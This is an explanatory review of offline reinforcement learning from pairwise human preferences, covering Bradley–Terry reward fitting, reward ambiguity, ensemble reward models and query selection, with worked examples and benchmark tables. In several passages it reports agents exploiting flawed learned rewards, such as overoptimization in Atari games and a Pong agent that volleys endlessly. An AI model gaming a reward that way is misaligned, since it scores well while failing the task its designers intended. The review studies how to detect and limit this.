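# Learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences in offline reinforcement learning: sample complexity and ensemble reward models

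## Learning a policy from recorded behaviour and pairwise choices

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine, often a real or simulated robot, using a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and a person's choices between pairs of short excerpts from it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to everything the machine does, and the machine improves by trial and error. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this function is hard to write for a task such as helping in a household. A badly written function can produce behaviour that scores well without doing the job. Trial and error on real equipment is slow and sometimes dangerous, and a simulator accurate enough to replace it may not exist. The offline method instead fits the reward function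 to the person's choices and trains the machine on the recordings alone.

### One robot task

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick a banana off a plate and lift it. Their set-up is small enough to illustrate the whole method.

Ten times a second, the controller receives the current *state* and responds with an *action*. The state here is a list of 521 numbers, of which 512 summarise a camera image and nine give the gripper's position, velocity and rotation and whether it is open or closed. The action is a small displacement of the gripper. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. A *trajectory* is one attempt from start to finish, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it.

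A *reward* is a number attached to one state and action, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy itself. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which the arithmetic below omits.

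### From recordings to a policy in three steps

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set out the procedure that most later work follows:

1. Cut fragments (short stretches of states and actions) out of the recordings, show them to a person two at a time, and store each choice as a preference label.
2. Fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to the labels. Then run it over the whole collection, so that every recorded step carries a predicted reward.
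3. Give the marked recordings to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a policy without any new trial.

In the banana task, an operator steered the arm by keyboard through 40 or 50 attempts (Luu and colleagues give both figures), about half of them successful. A person then compared five pairs of fragments. Each fragment had 16 steps and lasted 1.6 seconds, so the labels covered at most 160 steps, or 16 seconds of motion. The reward model supplied the rewards for all the other steps. A policy trained this way lifted the banana in five of ten test attempts, against two of ten for a policy that simply imitated the recordings. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but it is still striking that five comparisons yielded a usable reward at all.

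### How a choice becomes a reward

Fitting a reward to choices requires an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. Most of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It adds up the predicted rewards in each fragment and turns the difference between the two sums into a probability:

P(the person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(S_B − S_A))

The probability that a person chooses fragment A over fragment B is the logistic function of S_A − S_B, where S_A and S_B are the fragments' summed rewards. The probability is 0.5 when the sums are equal and about 0.95 when S_A is larger by 3. The model therefore allows for people sometimes choosing the worse fragment, and doing so more often when the sums are close.

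If fragment A has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its rewards sum to 1.5. If fragment B's rewards sum to 1.0, the difference is 0.5, and the model gives a probability of 0.62 that the person prefers A.

The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly that prediction fits what the person did. Write P for the probability above, and let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B:

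loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. Some experiments also accept "no preference" and record it as y = 0.5, which would make the loss in the example 0.72. With that label, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two sums are equal. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the total loss over all labels is as low as possible. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, this is the same as finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

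The adjustment follows the gradient of the loss. When the person chose A, the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of any one step in A is −(1 − P), here −0.38. For any step in B it is +0.38. The loss depends only on the total rewards of A and B, so every step in A rises by the same amount, regardless of its position or current reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 rise to 0.24, 0.54 and 0.84. If B also has three steps, its total falls from 1.0 to 0.89, and the probability of A rises from 0.62 to 0.67. If the person had chosen B, the derivative for each step in A would have been +0.62, and the rewards in A would have changed by more because the prediction had favoured A.

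A single label does not show which step led to the choice, so this has to be learned from differences between fragments. Suppose both fragments show the gripper closing on the banana, but only the chosen one shows the banana rising. Training raises the reward for closing because of the chosen fragment and lowers it because of the other. These changes roughly cancel, while the reward for rising still increases. Many varied pairs can separate the steps that matter from those that only accompany them. But if rising and an irrelevant feature, such as a shadow on the table, always occur together in the labelled pairs, the labels cannot be used to determine which of the two to reward.

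Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, quantified the effect of this loss of detail. They proved that when each recording carries only one numerical score for the whole trajectory, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the horizon. The known lower bound with a reward recorded at every step grows with the third power. Their hard case is a deterministic chain with two actions and good data, so the extra factor comes only from combining many rewards into one number. For pairwise choices, they proved only that a similar number of labels suffices, up to constants that depend on the choice model. The lower bound for numerical scores does not establish whether pairwise choices require that many labels.

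### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the predicted reward of every step in the example raises the sum for A to 31.5 and the sum for B to 31.0, since each fragment has three steps. The gap is still 0.5, so the probability is still 0.62. In general, adding a constant c to every step's reward raises the sum of every n-step fragment by n × c, which cancels when the sums of two fragments of equal length are subtracted. Reward functions that differ only by a constant therefore can't be told apart by comparing fragments of equal length, however many comparisons are collected.

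With a fixed horizon, the constant does no harm. If every attempt lasts 100 steps, it adds the same amount to every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

When attempts can end early, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy. Suppose a banana attempt ended as soon as the fruit was in the air. One reward function gives 1 to the lifting step and 0 to every other step, while another gives 1.5 and 0.5. The two functions agree on every equal-length comparison. Under the first, lifting the banana at step 20 earns 1 and hovering over the plate earns nothing. Under the second, lifting at step 20 earns 11 but hovering for 100 steps earns 50, so the best policy is to hover without lifting the banana.

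Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, make the same point with a grid world that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Shifting the reward to +1 per step makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy. In their own experiments, the standard model performed extremely badly without a correction in grid worlds with episodes of varying length, on real human choices as well as simulated ones. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why so many experimenters force every task to have a fixed length.

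Varying the fragments would, in principle, remedy this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited Bradley–Terry choices between fragments of any length, including a single step compared with an empty fragment, would determine the reward of every step that can occur. Choices between whole trajectories from the start do not rule out a reward function that adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, because the two cancel over the trajectory. This ambiguity does not change the best policy in the environment where people made the comparisons.

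The size of rewards can matter as well as their order. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal odds. The gamble is better by half a point on average, but if the prize is 9 instead of 11, it is worse by half a point. A person who always picked the fragment with the higher total would give identical labels in both cases, preferring a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss.

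Noisy choices help here because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of "wrong" choices depends on the gap in reward between the two options. Skalse and colleagues show that this frequency carries information about the size of the gap that perfectly consistent choices lack, but their result assumes unlimited data. Under the model, a person would choose safety over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. No realistic labelling budget would buy enough comparisons of those two outcomes to tell the prizes apart.

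### Learning without new trials

Once every recorded step has a predicted reward, learning a policy is an ordinary offline reinforcement learning problem, which would exist even if the rewards were perfect.

Many algorithms learn a *value* for each state and action, which is the return expected from taking that action there and then following the policy. They estimate it as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available in the next state. This can overestimate values when the recordings lack some of the available actions. Suppose a state allows ten gripper movements, each with a true value of 1. The recordings contain two of them, and the network estimates those two well. It has no data for the other eight, so it extrapolates, putting some at 0.4 and others at 1.7. The algorithm takes the maximum, 1.7, and uses it in the target for the previous step. The error then spreads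 back along the trajectory in the same way.

A robot that could practise would try the overrated movement, receive less reward than it had estimated, and correct the estimate. A robot learning offline cannot make this correction. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) reports that values are then grossly overestimated and policies exploit value that does not exist. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the overestimation to the same mechanism, in which the policy being trained differs from the one that produced the data, its updates rely on unfamiliar actions, and the errors accumulate.

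Unfamiliar states are a related hazard, which Levine and colleagues (2020) illustrate with plain imitation in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, a policy has some small chance of straying into a situation that the recordings do not contain, and it may then keep making mistakes for the rest of the attempt. Because it can stray at any of H steps and then make mistakes for up to H more, the error can grow with the square of the horizon, even when the recorded actions were all correct. If the learner can collect corrections in the situations it actually reaches, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon. Levine and colleagues present this argument about imitation as a warning about offline training more generally.

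Offline algorithms therefore stay close to the data. Some keep the policy near the recorded behaviour, and others deliberately underestimate values. The 2023 guarantees formalise the second approach as a rule called pessimism. The banana experiment used implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from recorded actions and so never evaluates untried ones.

A policy that stays close to the recorded data can still combine parts of different recordings. Shin and colleagues had recordings of a simulated robot travelling between random points in an open maze, none of which contained a full counter-clockwise circuit. They used a person's choices between fragments to fit a reward that favoured counter-clockwise movement. The offline algorithm then joined pieces of different journeys into a policy that circled the maze indefinitely.

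This was possible because of the recordings' *coverage*, the extent to which they contain the states and actions that a good policy would need. Coverage depends on the goal. Thousands of recordings of an arm moving above the plate cover "hover" very well and "lift" hardly at all. Theorists measure coverage as the ratio of how often the good policy encounters a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data, though later results refine this definition.

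### Three sources of error

A policy trained by this method can fail because there were too few labels. In the banana experiment, Luu and colleagues plotted the predicted rewards along one successful and one failed attempt. With five labels, the reward model scored the successful attempt sensibly but also gave high rewards to steps 11 to 20 of the failed one. In one photographed test, the trained policy gripped the banana and then let go without lifting it. This is consistent with a reward model that overrates almost-successful behaviour, but an offline algorithm trained on a few dozen recordings could also fail this way even with accurate rewards.

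The reward model is fitted to predict choices, whereas the policy is trained to maximise predicted reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to poor policies. Good average accuracy does not prevent this, because overestimating the reward of a few steps barely affects the loss but can lead the policy to favour those steps.

Too little coverage is a separate problem that more labels do not fix. If the operator never closed the gripper on a banana at the edge of the plate, comparing recorded fragments gives no evidence about what happens when the arm tries it. Even with a perfect reward model, the algorithm would have to guess the consequences of that movement. People also compare only behaviour in the recordings, so the reward model has to extrapolate beyond them, just as the value estimates do.

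The last source of error is a wrong model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, as this literature uses it, assumes that people add up the reward inside each fragment. Knox and colleagues give an example where that seems implausible. In one fragment, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the total reward and the crash is not shown, so the model favours the first fragment. Most viewers would presumably choose the second, because they judge where the fragment leads and how well the driver acted. Knox and colleagues propose a model based on the quality of decisions, one of several alternatives that later methods build on. Collecting more labels does not correct a wrong assumption about how people choose, because the fitted rewards converge on those that best explain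 the choices under that assumption.

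## 2017 to 2021: Reward networks fitted to clip comparisons, and the first ensembles

Before 2017, researchers who fitted rewards to human comparisons worked mostly on small problems and specified by hand the features a reward could depend on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used neural networks instead. This let them train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and agents that played Atari video games from the screen image. The agents learned online, continuing to act while people labelled their behaviour, but later offline work adopted much of the paper's method for fitting rewards, including the use of several reward models instead of one.

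### Fitting the reward while the agent acts

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the agent acted and learned from the rewards predicted by the current reward model. The second cut fragments of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and showed them to a person in pairs. The third kept refitting the reward model to the person's comparisons. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the random movements of an untrained policy. The rest came later, at a decreasing rate, so they included states the agent had only just learned to reach.

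Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward networks using the Bradley–Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss. They trained each network on a *bootstrap sample*, which contains as many labels as they had collected, picked at random with replacement. Some labels therefore appear several times, and on average about 37% (a share of 1/e) don't appear at all. With 700 labels, each network would learn from about 440 different ones. The team also held back a share of 1/e of the labels to test each network, presumably the ones missing from its sample. They then rescaled each network's rewards to a common mean and spread, and averaged the three.

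They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but a distracted person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, give the correction as a formula that replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. Suppose the reward model gives fragment A a probability of 0.999 and the person picks B. The correction lowers the loss from 6.9 to 3.0. The gradient with respect to the difference between the two summed rewards drops in size from about 1 to less than 0.02, so one slip barely changes the rewards. But a correct label has just as little effect when it contradicts a confident reward model.

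To choose queries, the program drew ten times as many pairs of fragments as the person would see. Each network predicted the preferred fragment in every pair, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The reasoning was that if networks fitted to overlapping sets of labels give different predictions for a pair, the existing labels are not enough to determine which fragment the person would prefer.

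### What the labels achieved

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels (computed from the hidden true reward), they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the learned reward gave credit earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

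Seven Atari games were harder. The agents received 5,500 human labels per game, and the results ranged from beating ordinary reinforcement learning in Enduro to failing the first level of Q\*bert. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often only matched 40% fewer scripted labels. Each result with human labels came from a single run, so these comparisons are rough.

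The method also worked on tasks that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for one Atari run. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns.

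They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using scripted labels. One variant kept the three networks but chose queries at random. Another used a single network, also with random queries, because one network gives no disagreement to measure. The difference between these two variants therefore measures the effect of averaging. Comparing the single network with the full method would also include the effect of query choice.

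Christiano and colleagues published these results as learning curves, averaged over three to five runs, and gave no overall figure for either change. They say that the ensemble helped in early experiments, but that choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. The 2017 experiments are thus weak evidence for both uses of an ensemble.

Fragment length had a clearer effect. On the robotics tasks, labels on single steps gave much worse results than the same number of labels on fragments. Longer fragments gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame.

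### Fewer labels, with and without an ensemble

Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble a year later. Choosing queries by its uncertainty estimates had worked no better than choosing them at random, and it slowed the reward model's updates. They were concerned with exploration in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that starts with random moves almost never scores, so a person comparing its clips has no basis for preferring one. They first trained the agent to imitate a few recorded games by an expert, then used up to 6,800 preference labels to improve on the imitation. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preference labels without the expert recordings produced no progress.

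*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) returned to three reward models and addressed the same problem without an expert. Before any labelling, the agent explored states far from those it had already visited, so that the first clips showed varied behaviour. It also stored all past experience and recomputed the rewards each time the reward model changed, so it could keep learning from old data. Offline methods also use a learned reward model to label stored data, but they do so only once, for the whole dataset.

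PEBBLE used 1,400 scripted labels to match an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Even with 2,100 labels, a reimplementation of the 2017 method did worse than its own counterpart trained on the true reward. People taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Better queries cannot explain much of this reduction in labels, since the choice of queries made no difference in the two easier tasks. Removing the recomputed rewards or the early exploration clearly hurt performance on a four-legged robot.

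### When disagreement picks good questions

Shin and colleagues write the 2017 rule as a formula. If a share p of the ensemble predicts that the person will prefer fragment A, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the ensemble splits evenly. With three members and simple votes, the disagreement is 0 if all three agree and 2/9 if one differs. This separates the pairs on which the members agree from those on which they disagree, but it cannot rank pairs within either group unless the program compares predicted probabilities instead of votes.

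Choosing uncertain pairs tends to help in control tasks, though mostly by a small amount. In PEBBLE, it beat random choice on the four-legged robot and generally helped in the harder manipulation tasks. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for comparing such methods, with scripted teachers that make mistakes or judge short-sightedly. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted ensemble disagreement because it had reliably led to the best policies among the rules compared in *B-Pref*. *LEMUR* (2026) reported only a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of ten times as many candidates, and found that how much behaviour each query covered mattered more.

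Results for language models vary more. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no significant gain over choosing comparisons at random when they used real human comparisons of summaries. They also built an artificial dataset to check the uncertainty estimates, which correlated only weakly with the truth.

Two studies from 2026 are much more favourable to choosing comparisons by disagreement. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, collected labels only for the prompts on which their ensemble disagreed most, and let the ensemble label the rest. Picking the same share of prompts at random produced a model that won fewer comparisons against its starting version at every labelling budget. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fewer than 20,000 labels on pairs chosen by disagreement to match a model trained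 on 200,000 labels from a fixed policy. But their method also collected labels online, and online labelling with random pairs already beat the fixed policy. In both studies, a larger reward model replaced the human judge, so the strongest results for disagreement come from simulated choices. The real human comparisons of 2022 showed no clear gain.

### What averaging can remove

Disagreement between the reward networks in an ensemble is useful only if it is higher where their predicted rewards are wrong. A short calculation shows how much of the error this disagreement can reveal and how much averaging their predictions can remove.

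Suppose M reward models each make an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation c. The variance of the summed errors is Mv from the individual models plus M(M − 1)cv from the pairs. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the mean error = v(c + (1 − c)/M)

With v = 1, c = 0.6 and M = 5, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Its square root, the typical size of the error, falls only from 1 to 0.82. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance stays above 0.6 however many there are.

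| Members | c = 0 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

By the same formula, M models do as well as M/(1 + (M − 1)c) independent ones, which is about 1.5 for the five models above. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured about the same number for four real reward models that scored language-model answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Their figure may be too pessimistic because they measured errors against another reward model, and any random error in that model looks like an error that all four share.

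*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a more extreme example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, while the random noise falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's.

The part of the error that averaging removes is closely tied to disagreement between the models. Afrin and Shihab show that, for models on a common scale, the expected disagreement is v(1 − c)(M − 1)/M. In the example with five models this is 0.32, exactly how much averaging reduced the variance. The average still has a variance of 0.68.

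An error shared by every member of an ensemble adds nothing to their disagreement. Suppose that in every labelled pair from the banana task, a shadow crossed the table whenever the fruit rose. A step with the shadow and no banana is worth 0, but five reward models might score it at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is wrong by 1, while their standard deviation is only 0.14. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect such an error, because the models could give the same five scores if the true reward were 1 and the average were right. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a new label, can distinguish the two cases. Later work on language models used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, but these methods have the same limit.

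### Putting the members on one scale

The formula assumes that a reward gap of 1 has the same meaning in every member, but fitting to comparisons does not ensure this. If the labels are perfectly consistent, multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten keeps every pair in the same order and lowers the loss. The size of the rewards then depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalises large values, so two equally good members can end up with very different spreads of reward.

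Without rescaling, an ensemble member with widely spread rewards can outweigh the others in a plain average. Suppose two members score step X higher than step Y by 1, and a third member scores Y higher by 5 only because all its rewards are five times as spread out. The plain average favours Y by 1. Dividing each member's rewards by their spread reduces the third member's gap to 1, so the average favours X by 1/3.

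Constant offsets between members' rewards cause another problem. If one member's rewards are 10 higher everywhere, the members appear to disagree about every step, even though the offset changes neither the ranking of steps by average reward nor which of two equal-length fragments each member scores higher.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with both problems by giving each member the same mean and spread. PEBBLE limits each member's outputs to between −1 and 1, although one member could still use the whole range and another only a tenth of it. Matching the overall mean and spread also has limits, because, as Afrin and Shihab point out, a model can be well calibrated overall and still give too high a score on a particular prompt.

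### What makes the members differ

Since c sets the limit, an ensemble helps more when its members make different mistakes. The easiest way to get different mistakes is to train each network from different random weights, because many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well and training from different starts leads to different settings. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained from separate starts differed more in their predictions than networks sampled near a single solution.

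Bootstrap sampling makes ensemble members more varied, but each member trains on fewer distinct examples. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that image classifiers trained on resampled data made a less accurate ensemble than classifiers that differed only in their random start. Training on 63% of the images without duplicates reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so the missing examples caused most of the loss. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that resampling made results worse.

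These results concern the accuracy of the ensemble's average, but choosing queries also requires estimating where the ensemble is uncertain. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) used a simulation with protein data to separate the variance caused by chance differences in the data from the variance caused by random starts. Below about 5,000 data points, the differences in the data contributed more. With only 700 preference labels, members that share every label may therefore agree too closely. The simulation predicted numbers instead of choices, so it supports the 2017 design only indirectly. Resampling also cannot create a missing comparison, so if no labelled pair separates the shadow from the rising banana, no bootstrap sample will.

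Sharing part of the network raises c. The robotics reward models of 2017 had two layers of 64 units, so training three of them took little compute. Asghari and colleagues started from a language model with nine billion parameters and, instead of training separate copies, attached 100 small networks, called heads, to one shared body, which added less than 5% to the parameter count. But if the body represents two different answers by almost the same numbers, all the heads will tend to score them alike, and the mistake will not show up as disagreement.

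To keep the heads different, Asghari and colleagues gave each one an extra random network that training never changes. The trainable part of the head can learn to compensate for this network where there are labels, but elsewhere the random differences remain and make the heads disagree. Singhal and colleagues instead penalised each member for moving away from its own random starting weights. Both methods preserve differences among the members, but neither adds information that the shared body lacks.

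### Visiting the error and asking again

The agents of 2017 to 2021 could correct reward errors shared by all ensemble members without relying on the ensemble. When the reward model overrated a behaviour, the agent soon produced a lot of it. The behaviour then appeared in the fragments, a person labelled it as bad, and the next fit lowered its reward.

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents without this correction, collecting all the labels at the start of training. The reward models then captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley endlessly.

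Early labels come from clumsy behaviour, which alone might explain that failure. In a more demanding test, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, fitted to labels from the whole of training, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The frozen models did not give significantly better results than online training in any game, and gave much worse results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, a pattern known as overoptimization. When labelling continued during training, they saw temporary drops in the score but no lasting exploitation of the reward model.

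The agents in both tests could explore freely and so search for loopholes. An offline algorithm that stays close to its recordings has less opportunity to find them, so these failures do not show how often offline training would go wrong. They do show that some errors would be harder to correct offline. A person can still label more of the recorded fragments, and disagreement can still help to choose them, but if the policy heads for an overrated state that is missing from the recordings, the person has no fragment of it to label.

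## 2021 to 2024: Reward learning moves to fixed datasets

An online agent needs a real machine or an accurate simulator to keep producing new behaviour for people to label. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, needed neither because they took every fragment to be labelled from existing recordings. In 2023, Shin and colleagues published a fuller version with more tests and a small user study. The method's components were familiar, and the new claim was that recordings made for other purposes contain enough variety to teach a machine what a particular person wants.

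### Searching the recordings for questions

The program first cuts many random pairs of fragments out of the recordings. A person labels a few of them, and the program fits its reward models to these labels. In each later round, the program scores the remaining pairs by how much a label would help, the person labels the highest-scoring ones, and the program trains the reward models a little further. Policy training begins after the last round. The maze tasks started with five labelled pairs and added one per round. The task with a simulated running robot, whose state has 17 numbers instead of the maze's four, started with 50 and added ten per round.

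The score depends on how uncertain the reward models are, which Shin and colleagues measured in two ways. One was an ensemble of seven networks trained from different random weights, which gave enough variety without bootstrap sampling. The other was a single network with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of a layer, here the last one. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but Shin and colleagues left it on, ran each fragment through the network 30 times, and treated the results as the predictions of 30 models. This requires training only one network, but all 30 predictions depend on the same earlier layers and so can share errors.

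They also compared two rules for scoring a pair. One was disagreement, the p(1 − p) rule from 2017. With seven models it can take only four values, from 0 to 0.24, so many pairs tie. The other, *information gain*, uses the predicted probabilities instead of votes. It relies on the entropy of a choice in which the person prefers A with probability q:

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The entropy is 0 when the choice is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at q = 0.5. Information gain is the entropy of the models' average probability minus the average of their individual entropies. It is high when some models give probabilities near 0 and others give probabilities near 1.

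Two pairs scored by four models show how the rules can differ:

| Pair | Predicted probabilities of preferring A | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Disagreement selects pair 1 because the models' votes split evenly. But every model assigns each option a probability near 50%, so neither answer would be strong evidence against any of them. Information gain selects pair 2, where the label will contradict either one confident model or three. Information gain is therefore the better rule in theory.

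### Tasks that barely need a reward

Before comparing the rules, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual test tasks need a learned reward at all. They took 17 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an algorithm that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by unusually high returns. Each score is an average of three runs:

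| Task | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 | 4.6% |
| HalfCheetah random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| Flow Merge | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| Maze2D-Umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |

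Hopper is a one-legged robot, HalfCheetah a running robot, and Flow Merge a traffic simulation. On Hopper medium-replay, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one, so a high score there is not evidence that a reward model has learned anything. Offline algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour can do well without an informative reward if that behaviour is good enough. In the Maze2D-Umaze recordings, a ball travels to randomly chosen places in a small maze. Imitating them does not take the ball to the goal, and the constant reward scored little better than random movement.

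The last column, degradation, measures how much performance depends on the reward. It is the gap between the true reward's score and the best of the three uninformed scores, divided by the gap between the true reward's score and the worst of them. For Maze2D-Umaze, this is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or about 87%. Degradation is zero if an uninformed score is the highest. Shin and colleagues aimed to keep tasks with a degradation above 20%, and selected two mazes, Flow Merge, HalfCheetah random, and a task in which a robot arm operates objects in a kitchen.

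HalfCheetah random falls just short of this rule, since its published scores give a degradation of 19.98%, which rounds to 20.0%. In the 2021 preprint, Shin and colleagues divided by the true reward's score and set the threshold at 25%. That formula made HalfCheetah random the clearest case, with a degradation of 539%, because its true score of 11 is so close to zero. The revised formula removes this distortion.

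The selection also depends on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, scored 5,603 on HalfCheetah medium-replay with the true reward but only 1,145 with the average reward. On Hopper medium-replay, its score fell from 2,484 to 1,970. AWR lost little on Hopper partly because it had gained little from the true reward, scoring less than half as high as CQL. Failing the test is therefore a warning about a particular combination of recordings and algorithm, and a task that fails with AWR may still be informative with CQL.

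### Chosen questions against random ones

Shin and colleagues then compared the query rules on the five selected tasks, using scripted labels and three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained with the true reward gets 100:

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, information gain | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, information gain | Dropout, disagreement |
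|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 78.2 | 89.2 | 93.5 | 61.3 | 88.0 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 71.6 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 44.4 | 52.6 |
| HalfCheetah random | 96.1 | 100.6 | 113.7 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Flow Merge | 110.1 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen complete | 79.6 | 158.8 | 105.0 | 65.4 | 48.5 |

In Shin and colleagues' experiments, ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five tasks, although they conclude that it "outperforms the random baseline for all 5 tasks". The exception was Flow Merge, where disagreement scored 89.0 and random queries 110.1. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that random queries did best on that task. Dropout did worse than random queries in nine of its ten comparisons.

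Even the wins are less certain than the plain averages suggest. An appendix gives the interquartile mean, which with three runs mostly reflects the middle run. By that measure, the advantage of disagreement over random queries shrinks from 15.3 points to 6.7 on Maze2D-Umaze and from 14.8 to 0.8 on Maze2D-Medium. One bad run with random queries probably accounts for much of the difference in the plain averages. The appendix omits Flow Merge.

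Disagreement queries also lost their advantage in the mazes when Shin and colleagues trained the policies with CQL instead of AWR. Disagreement queries scored 54.8 on Maze2D-Umaze and 33.1 on Maze2D-Medium, while random queries scored 87.0 and 41.1. The researchers suggest that query rules interact with the policy algorithm in complex ways.

Better queries produced more accurate reward models, but not always better policies. On Flow Merge, reward models trained on queries chosen by disagreement predicted 88.1% of held-out preferences after ten rounds, compared with 84.1% for random queries, but led to a worse policy. On Maze2D-Medium, choosing queries by information gain with an ensemble gave higher accuracy than disagreement, 82.4% compared with 78.3%, but also a worse policy.

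Shin and colleagues tested ensemble size on Hopper medium, where ensembles of three, seven and fourteen models scored 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100. A constant reward had already scored 1,193 there, so the differences are poor evidence about the quality of the learned rewards. Later rules for choosing queries consider what the policy needs as well as the reward model's uncertainty.

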